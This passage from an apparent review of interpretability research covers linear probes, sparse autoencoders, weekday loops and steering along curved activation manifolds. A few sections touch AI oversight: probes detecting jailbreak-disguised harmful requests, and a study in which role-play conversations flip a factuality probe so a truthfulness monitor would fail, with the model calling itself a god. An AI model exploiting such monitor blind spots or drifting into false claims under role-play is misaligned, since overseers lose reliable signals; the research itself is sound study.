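Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until examples with the concept get high probabilities and the others get low ones. In the earlier toy example, the polite requests were at (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3), and the curt ones were at (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5 makes w·h + b positive for every polite request and negative for every curt one.

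Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, a name belongs to a basketball player or a tweet is happy. They used the last token's activation from each text, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

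Suppose that the later layers of the toy model read only the second number of each activation. The probe would still be perfect because it reads the first number, but the model wouldn't use that number. A successful probe shows only that a linear formula can extract the information, not that the model uses it.

A linear probe can fit its training data even when the labels are arbitrary. In 4,096 dimensions it has 4,097 parameters, enough to fit almost any set of 4,097 activations. Testing on new examples catches most of this overfitting, but if the same words appear in the training and test texts, the probe can still pass by memorising a label for each word.

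*Control tasks* measure how much a probe gains from such memorising. The researcher gives every word a random but fixed label, so that "cat" is always class A and "dog" always class B, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The labels have nothing to do with language, so any success on new sentences comes from memorised words. If a probe reached 97% on nouns and verbs but also 95% on random labels, the 97% would be little evidence that the layer organises words by grammar. A gap of 30 points would be much better evidence. But because a control task tests only the probe, it can't show whether later layers ignore the information, as they do in the toy model.

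### From superposition to a dictionary of features

Someone has to name a concept before training a probe for it. Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without a list. They rely on the *superposition* hypothesis, that real models do store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap. An activation is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

in which the f's are directions and nearly all of the strengths a are zero.

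Three directions can share a plane if they point 120 degrees apart, say f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only f₁ is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the right strengths. If f₁ and f₂ are both active with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the dot products are about 1, 1 and −2. Setting the negative number to zero now gives the right directions but only half their strength, because f₁ and f₂ interfere with each other.

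A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from a large sample of activations. An encoder computes strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the learned directions, weighted by z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first part penalises errors and the second penalises strength, so most entries of z end up at zero. A popular variant called TopK simply keeps the K largest strengths. The learned entries are the *features*, and there are usually many times more of them than dimensions, for example 131,072 features for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B.

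The features have no names at first. To label a feature, researchers show a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and ask for a description. They then check how well a language model can use that description to predict where the feature is active in other texts.

Many features have clear meanings. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give examples from a small one-layer model, such as features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. They also cite later work that scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One feature responds to passages about the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. These passages share few words, so the feature probably tracks the topic rather than a particular string.

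### Whether the features belong to the model

If a dictionary listed the model's own concepts, training it again from a different random start should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine between partners, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine was at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Some of the unshared features had sensible labels, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses concepts that another run finds.

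The defenders reply that dictionaries from different runs may represent the same thing in different coordinates. If activations fill a plane evenly, two perpendicular axes describe them as well as any rotated pair, and the random start determines which pair a run learns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or nearly none. Part of the difference from the earlier figures may come from dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Removing unstable features damaged the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable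 features were also more superficial, with 39% of their labels mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces. This is limited support because these subspaces take up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length. But the features' directions aren't arbitrary, since a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well in another.

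Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest why feature dictionaries can be ambiguous in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Concepts such as age, temperature and the days of the week lie along curves or curved surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, and a dictionary tends to cover each shape with many overlapping patches. Different runs can divide the shape differently and reconstruct the activations equally well. A label for one patch then describes only part of the concept, or something that isn't there.

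Labels can also score well on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of matching average and spread, then trained dictionaries on the resulting activations. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the labels predicted the features' activity about as well as they did for the trained model. They fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. A random network's activations still contain information about the input token, and a feature for one token is easy to label. Most features of the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, with little change across layers. In the trained model, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A high average label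 score is therefore not evidence of learned concepts, but it is some evidence if a feature responds to a variety of tokens.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. The test used artificial activations of 100 numbers each, generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

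Korznikov and colleagues' test on real models is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it looks, because their baseline left plenty of room for learning. They forced each feature to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The resulting dictionaries got label scores of 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and were about as good for editing facts. But a direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with a random vector and 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that vector, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.6 is a close match. Completely frozen random directions did worse at editing, with scores of 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. They present the results as a criticism of the usual metrics, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

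The most ambitious defence is Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that each text's activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that texts exist for a rich variety of combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per text, and that any dictionary with a shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. For example, someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "nosidewalk sidewalktree", so the new word saves nothing. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole list recovers the most common features first, and a larger one keeps them.

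The tests used two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. A standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation usually produced no shared directions across collections, and never more than 15%.

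The preference for common features agrees with the artificial test of Korznikov and colleagues. But most designs in that test missed over 90% of the 3,200 features even though the dictionaries had room for all of them. The proof assumes that training gets close to the best possible dictionary, which may not be true for rare features. Embedding models also differ from the middle layers of a model that writes text. As of late 2026, a feature that recurs across random starts and dictionary sizes is reasonable evidence of something in the model or its data, and much stronger evidence than a feature from a single run, even one with a good label.

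### Dictionaries against simple probes

If a feature dictionary isolates a model's concepts, it should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 tasks. For each task, they selected the classifier that did best on validation data, first from several ordinary classifiers and then from a set that also included probes built on 16 or 128 dictionary features. A feature-based probe was selected for 14 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them didn't improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data either, and ordinary probes also did better with mislabelled training data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same team recalls that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

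Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of disguise. A probe using one dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe using about 20 could but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Linear probes trained on activations rebuilt from the dictionary also did worse, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded relevant information. As a result, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They also noted that the features active on an arbitrary sentence often have no clear explanation, particularly when they are only weakly active.

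Peng, Movva and colleagues answer that these tasks all start from a known concept, for which researchers can collect examples. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. This is a fair defence of dictionaries, and Smith and colleagues did find theirs helpful for spotting unexpected flaws in their data. But it gives little support to the idea that features are the units of a concept space, because Smith and colleagues found a usable direction for harmful intent without a matching feature. They leave open whether the dictionary missed a concept that the model represents, or whether the probe's direction was a combination of many other concepts.

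### Quality dimensions and convex regions

Gärdenfors's theory makes two more specific demands, that objects have positions on quality dimensions such as sweetness and that concepts occupy convex regions.

*Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* tested the first demand with 590 foods that twelve trained tasters had rated for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. The researchers gave GPT-3 phrases such as "apple tastes" and ranked the foods by the probability of "sweet" as the next word. For the largest version, the rank correlation with the tasters was 0.55 for sweetness, 0.63 for saltiness and only 0.27 for bitterness. The model ranked cooked green cabbage 49th for sweetness and a cracker with Nutella 324th, while the tasters' ratings placed them 512th and 5th. DeBERTa, a far smaller model finetuned on common properties of objects, reached 0.69 for sweetness.

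Some of these errors may come from the test itself, because the probability of "sweet" depends both on how sweet a food is and on how likely a writer is to mention it, and people seldom point out that chocolate spread is sweet. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. The study shows that some taste information gets into models from text alone, but it looked at their outputs, not their activations. A probe could test whether sweetness has its own dimension inside a model.

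Successful linear probes provide some evidence for convexity. A linear probe's score at any point on the line between two activations lies between their scores. So if a probe gives all French texts positive scores and all other texts negative ones, no straight line between two French activations can pass through a non-French one.

Convexity is easy to satisfy, though. The region of the final layer where "queen" has the highest logit is convex in any model with a softmax output, trained or not, because if "queen" has the highest logit at both ends of a line segment, it also has the highest everywhere in between. And when there are fewer examples than dimensions, even random labels will usually pass a convexity test, for the same reason that a probe can fit them. A convincing test of convexity in a trained network, the subject of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*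 (2023), therefore needs many examples and a comparison with random labels. Passing the test also reveals little about the points between examples, because ordinary activations may never reach those points if the activations lie on a curve, as with the ring of weekdays.

### How much of the structure models share

If the structure comes from the statistics of text, separately trained models should learn similar versions of it. Each model's space can have any rotation, so their coordinates can't be compared directly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* instead compares how words relate to one another within each model. For each of 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the researchers tabulated the similarity between the activations of every pair of words. They then measured how well these tables agreed across models, on a scale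 from 0 to 1. At matching relative depths, agreement stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers. The models agreed with one another better than with Word2Vec, and scrambling the context reduced the agreement, so simple word counts don't explain all of the agreement.

The six families are only partly independent. Three of the Mistral models were derived from a larger one by compression, and developers train on much of the same web text. The result is good evidence that similar training produces similar relations among concepts, at least in English, but it doesn't show whether very different data would produce them too.

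The study also measured how context changes a word's activation. The researchers placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that asked for other things, such as the feelings a word evokes, and recorded the shift between the two activations. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to shift less, and concrete words shifted in more uniform directions than abstract ones, though these correlations were modest (about −0.2 to −0.4). The shifts had a common pattern across models. To predict how a new word would shift in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers averaged the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had shifted similarly in Qwen2.5-7B. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights.

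They correctly emphasise that no single vector captures all these shifts, but one average vector still captures a good deal of what context does to a word. By their figures, a typical shift is 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas random directions in such a space would be about 90 degrees away. What the average vector leaves out differs from word to word, which is a problem for steering every context with the same vector.

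### Directions that drift during a conversation

A longer context can substantially change how a model represents a concept. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with the answer already filled in, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They trained a probe on the activation at the word "yes" or "no" to separate factual from non-factual answers. To track this separation over a conversation, they computed a margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

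Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples turned the margin negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that tracked the facts in both settings. Like a random-label control, this removes one way the probe could succeed for the wrong reason.

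The improved probe still failed in longer conversations. After a replayed conversation about machine consciousness, the margin for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" turned negative. Since the right answers to those questions are debatable, the researchers also used a role play in which a model endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about chakras also turned negative, and the model's own accuracy on them fell from 78% to zero. The margin for general science questions stayed positive, and the model still answered 95% of them correctly. When a script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories presented as science fiction had much less effect.

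The same probe kept working for general science, so the factuality direction was still there. The conversation's own statements had moved from one side of it to the other. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing, which fits the swings in the argument. A direction like this may represent what the current speaker would treat as true, which would be indistinguishable from factuality in short, ordinary prompts. If so, a monitor that flags non-factual statements would fail in the conversations where it is most needed.

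### What reading can settle

Activations at one layer can't show whether later layers use a direction found there. Suppose two models have identical weights up to layer 20, but someone has edited the later weights of one so that they ignore the politeness direction. Every probe, dictionary and similarity score computed from the activations at layer 20 is the same for both models, although only one uses the direction. No control task can remove this limit, because the models differ only in their later weights.

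Reading is better at ruling things out. Later layers compute only from the activations they receive, so information missing from every token's activation at a layer can't affect anything after it. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, though, since it may be in a form the probe can't read. Reading can also refute a claim about what a direction means, as the replayed conversations did for factuality. But to tell the two imaginary models apart, a researcher has to push the activations at layer 20 along the politeness direction and see whether the output changes.

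## Experiments that move along curved representations

The most careful experiments on whether a concept's geometry affects a model's output use small families of concepts, such as days and months, because these are easier to test than a concept like politeness. The days of the week have a fixed order, each has one name, and "Two days from Monday is" has one right answer. Politeness has no agreed list of values, and no single word shows that steering worked.

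### Loops of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one direction. They grouped similar features of sparse autoencoders and plotted the activations that each group rebuilds. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a loop in calendar order, and so did the months. It takes two numbers to give a position on a loop. If Monday is day 0, day k has the position

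(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and the researchers trained a linear probe to read this position from the activation at the day's name.

They then used the probe to change the day. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation at "Monday" to Thursday's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If a model uses the circle, Saturday should now have a higher logit than Wednesday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, such changes shifted the logits almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. GPT-2 has the same loops but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with about 7 expected from guessing, so, as with Word2Vec, the presence of a loop doesn't mean the model computes with it.

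The experiment shows that the answer depends on the day encoded in the circle, but not whether the model gets from Monday to Wednesday by rotating the point two sevenths of a turn or by some other method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 and later converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an unrelated sum, the model usually answered 14 or, oddly, 114, and never became more likely to name a month. The totals 9 and 21 also remained distinct at this layer, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.

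A loop for the answer can't be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25. This model represents both the month in the question and the finished answer as loops, and it uses numbers for the calculation in between.

### Distances along two curves

Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of the same model, where the answer is already complete. They asked it simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged the last token's activations over all questions with the same answer. They projected these averages, or *centroids*, onto the 64 directions of greatest variation and fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes through every centroid. The spline is their estimate of the *activation manifold*, the curve or surface that a model's ordinary activations lie on or near for a family of related concepts.

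They fitted a second curve to the outputs. For each weekday, they averaged the model's probabilities for the seven days, with one extra entry for all other words. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the output distributions also form a loop. To measure distance between distributions, the researchers used the Hellinger distance,

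d(p, q) = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

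The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages result partly from the method. The researchers fixed the order in advance, so distance along either curve grows with the number of steps. In a space with many dimensions, two splines through randomly scattered points would also correlate almost perfectly if they passed through the points in the same order. The low straight-line correlations are more informative because they show the activation curve bends so much that two ages far apart in years may be fairly close in activation space.

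### From Monday to Thursday by two routes

Correlations can't show what happens when someone moves an activation, so Wurgaft and colleagues compared two ways of getting from one centroid to another in 50 steps:

straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the spline, and s converts a position into an activation. At each step the researchers inserted the activation and recorded the model's probabilities, averaged over 16 prompts. On the path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through the days in order along the curve but jumped along the straight line.

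A simplified example shows why. Suppose the logits for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 10, 6, 3 and 1 at Monday's centroid, and 1, 3, 6 and 10 at Thursday's. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so assume that the logits change in proportion to the activation. Halfway along the straight line, each logit is then the average of its two end values:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
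|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Halfway | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| End | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

On the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday never have the highest logit. Among these four days, Monday still has about 90% of the probability a quarter of the way along, and Thursday has about 90% at three quarters. The highest logit among the days also drops from 10 to 5.5 in the middle, so an unrelated word with a constant logit of 6 would briefly have a higher logit than any of the days. Wurgaft and colleagues sometimes saw this happen with unrelated words. The curve avoids both problems because it passes through the centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday, where those days have the highest logits.

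Straight steering from Monday to Thursday skips the days in between when each day's logit has a sharp peak, as it does in a model that is usually confident of one answer. If the logits for Monday through Thursday were instead 10, 9, 6 and 1 at Monday's centroid and 1, 6, 9 and 10 at Thursday's, the same straight line would make Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer along the way.

To score whole paths, the researchers measured how far the output at each step was from the nearest point on the output curve, using

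D(p, q) = −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)

and added up the results. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 against 13.49. Over the four tasks, steering along the curve did 2.8 times better on average. A small video model trained on a car in a valley gave a visible version of the same contrast. Along the straight path the predicted car blurred and then reappeared near its destination, while along the curve it drove up the hill.

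The comparison favours the curve in two ways. First, every centroid on the curve is an average of activations that already produce the corresponding answer, so the outputs there should be close to natural ones almost by construction. Second, straight-line steering overwrote the whole activation, including whatever else the prompt had contributed, whereas steering along the curve changed only the 64 main directions and kept the rest. The basic steering recipe also keeps the prompt's other contributions. The researchers did not report a straight-line version that kept the rest, so the share of the improvement due to the curve's shape is unknown.

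### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call *pullback*. They chose a path along the output curve, such as the natural sequence of distributions from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted ten control points until the model's probabilities matched the chosen path as closely as possible. The search objective did not include closeness to the activation curve.

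The search moved toward the curve. The researchers measured closeness with R², which is 1 for a path on the curve and falls as the squared distances from the curve grow relative to the path's variation. The average R² was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight lines. This is better evidence than the distance correlations, because the search could have ended elsewhere.

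For ages the average was only 0.47, against 0.24 for the straight line, so the paths stayed well away from the curve even though the search was optimizing them for natural outputs. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also had to add a small penalty on activations of unusual length, because the search could otherwise drift toward them as a shortcut. Following the activation curve is thus one good way to produce a natural sequence of outputs, but the search sometimes finds ways to do so without natural activations. This agrees with the algebra behind the claim that steering vectors are not unique.

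### Whether anything lies between two days

A spline through the centroids for the seven days assigns an activation to every point between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model uses it. Engels and colleagues had seen nothing between neighbouring days in their plots, but they found some signs of continuity when phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly toward Tuesday.

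*Spokes, not a Ring* tests what lies between the days on the loop, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering around the loop at layer 28 changed the output fairly smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Steering at layer 2 changed it in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The researchers also measured how strongly a small push at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven days, and the insensitive regions extended inward and outward from each day like the spokes of a wheel. These results suggest that steering at layer 28 is smooth largely because the layer is close to the output, so a change in the activation translates almost directly into a change in the logits.

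The researchers tested whether positions between neighbouring days on the loop represent the hours between those days. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway toward a neighbouring day, which changed the predicted time by barely a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the loop's plane, computed from early and late times of day, changed it by one to two hours. Phrases about time shifted activations around the loop by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

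When prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" expressed greater doubt between two days, the activation moved toward the centre of the loop, along the line from one of the days, rather than into the gap between them. Wurgaft and colleagues had found a compatible pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where questions with bigger additions, and so less certain answers, formed separate rings. In both studies, uncertainty had its own dimension instead of a position between days.

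Activations from ordinary text also left the gaps between days mostly empty. The researchers took 49,678 web excerpts that ended in the name of a day and swapped in each of the other six days to isolate the effect of context. Context shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

The low sensitivity near each day is less conclusive than the other results, because the logits of the day names account for much of the pattern and nobody fully understands why such insensitive regions arise. Days are also a poor test of continuity, since no day exists between Monday and Tuesday. Temperature and colour have intermediate values, and Bhalla and colleagues designed a steering test for them that moves the activation through a series of averages from cold to hot or from one hue to the next.

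The steering results for weekdays suggest that the curve passes through real model states in the right order, but that the smooth path between those states comes from the spline rather than the model.

### Spaces learned within the prompt

Word statistics can explain why pretraining arranges months in a loop, but not why a model would adopt a layout invented for a single prompt. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) introduced a task with such a layout. The researchers assigned unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to the points of a grid or ring, then gave a model a long sequence in which each word neighboured the one before it in that layout. With enough context, the words' activations took on the same layout.

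Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to such activations in Llama 3.1 8B, using walks of 2,048 words on a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder. Both shapes have two coordinates, so the researchers could test whether steering changes one without changing the other. When they steered along the fitted surface, the predicted position moved smoothly along a single column or row. Straight-line steering again made the probability jump between the endpoints.

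This limits the claim that prompts select among stored concepts. Pretraining can't have supplied a space in which "apple" is next to "sand", because the researchers assigned the positions at random. The model must have built that arrangement while reading the prompt, though it learned how to build such arrangements in pretraining.

A layout learned this way can be hard for the model to use later. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. The models reliably chose a valid neighbour when they continued a walk directly, but often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. Their activations encoded the layout equally well in both cases.

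In a harder test, the models saw a walk and then examples of a rule such as "go two steps down the grid". On a 4 × 4 grid, they applied the rule correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt included every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. By the time the models reached the examples, their activations for the same words reflected the grid less well. Wurgaft and colleagues achieved smooth control over the next word in a walk, where the layout is easiest to use.

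The model may not need the layout to predict that next word, since it could copy what followed the current word earlier in the walk. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two competing layouts and found both layouts in the activations at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Replacing late-layer activations with those from a walk on one layout almost fully transferred the preference for that layout. Adding a steering vector computed from the difference between the layouts also moved predictions the intended way, while control vectors of the same length did not. The researchers conclude that the model infers the layout and copies recent steps in parallel. The steering vector's success suggests that moving activations in a straight line can be enough to choose between two layouts, even if moving around within one requires a curve.

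### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Numerical tasks let researchers check an off-target effect exactly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second curve.

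They then steered from a mean of 300 toward 700, aiming for 500. Steering along a straight line produced a mean of 500 but a much wider distribution, so the model became less certain. Steering along a spline through the intermediate averages also moved the mean but kept the spread close to 100.

This damage is not a mathematical necessity. The log-probability of a normal distribution falls with the square of the distance from its mean, which is the slow-then-fast pattern that lets a straight line visit the days in order. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives

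−½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (2 · 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²) + constant

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. The researchers steered at the last layer, where little remains except the step to the logits, so an exact bell curve at each end should have survived. The model's log-probabilities probably depart from the ideal far from the mean, where every number has almost no probability and errors cost little in training.

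An independent reproduction found the same curves and the same difference between straight and spline steering. Even with the original code, it failed to reproduce a supporting result about how accurately one can estimate the probe for a given mean from the probes for other means.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered with a smoothly changing series of probe directions, but this preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500. They could not predict the activation for an arbitrary mean and standard deviation by adding a step along one curve to a step along the other, so setting both requires mapping the whole surface.

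The model's own behaviour also complicates the idea that the curve is the natural route. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adapted quickly, but its distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Widening is a reasonable response to surprising data. A path that keeps the spread fixed is useful for control, but the model takes a different path when it adapts to new data.

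### Endpoints, routes and open-ended concepts

The straight line and the curve end at the same centroid, so following the curve has little advantage if the goal is only to make the model answer "Thursday". The curve matters when the goal is an intermediate state, such as a mean of 500 or a slightly more formal letter. Intermediate states are common in practice because the basic recipe doesn't specify an endpoint, and researchers choose the steering strength by trial and error.

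The successful cases are also unusually convenient. Days, ages and grid positions have a known order, which the researchers used to fit most of their curves, and they could read the result from one word or number. Wurgaft and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would work for refusal, sycophancy and persuasion. Honesty and cruelty pose the same difficulty. To fit a spline for honesty, a researcher would need texts graded from dishonest to honest, but there is no agreed order for a white lie, a misleading omission and an exaggeration, and they may not belong on one line. The result would also appear over whole paragraphs instead of in one word.

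Psychologists have long arranged emotions by pleasantness and arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering vectors for emotions form a circle in a plane with those two axes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a bent curve, with positive and negative emotions on two arms that meet at neutral. Its researchers therefore tested steering between anger and joy in two stages, passing through neutral. On a circle, the route could also go around through other strong emotions. The choice of route depends on the shape, which the two studies describe differently, perhaps because they used different methods to find it.

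Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied a far more open-ended family of about 2,000 *personas*, the characters or stable sets of traits that a model can enact. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answer 40 questions as each persona and averaged each persona's activations. The averages varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, too many for a single curve to represent. The researchers therefore linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, rather than putting the personas in order, and steered along the shortest path through this network, smoothed into a curve.

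They compared steering along the network with straight-line steering on pairs for which the two paths differed most. In Llama 3.1 8B, replies at each intermediate point were more similar to one another with network steering, averaging 0.72 against 0.58. Personality scores moved toward the target persona on 69% of steps along the network, against 52% on the straight line, which is barely above chance. Human raters also found the network dialogues somewhat more natural, scoring them 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41. The two methods performed about equally well where the network path was nearly straight.

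These gains are real but harder to interpret than a path that passes through the weekdays in order. Replies can be similar because the character is consistent or because it is repetitive. The network path is also designed to stay near existing personas, so the midpoint between a cautious doctor and a reckless pirate may be a convincing third character instead of a blend of the two.

Curvature may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used distances between activations to predict which of two personas would behave more like a third. In Llama, ordinary distance was right 62.1% of the time and distance through the network 68.2%. Rescaling the directions according to how much personas vary along them, without using any curvature, was enough to reach 64.3%.

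## Steering toward open-ended concepts, compared with prompting and finetuning

Fitting a curve requires concepts with a known order, but most qualities people want in a model's text have no such order. To make a model mention baseball, write like Shakespeare or tell the truth, researchers usually collect labelled examples, compute a change to the activations and judge the resulting text. Their methods variously treat a concept as a direction, an entry in a dictionary, an angle, a volume, or something that depends on the context.

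### Directions and dictionary entries

Contrastive addition treats a concept as a direction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) recounts that Activation Addition used the difference between two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and that Contrastive Activation Addition, the basic steering recipe, averaged such differences over many examples.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an unbalanced choice of topics distorts these averages. They drew about 90% of their training examples from one cluster of topics. The resulting vectors pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.85, and steering scores fell by 46%. Their remedy is a filter. For each concept they compute

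A = S(target) − r·(average S of the other concepts)

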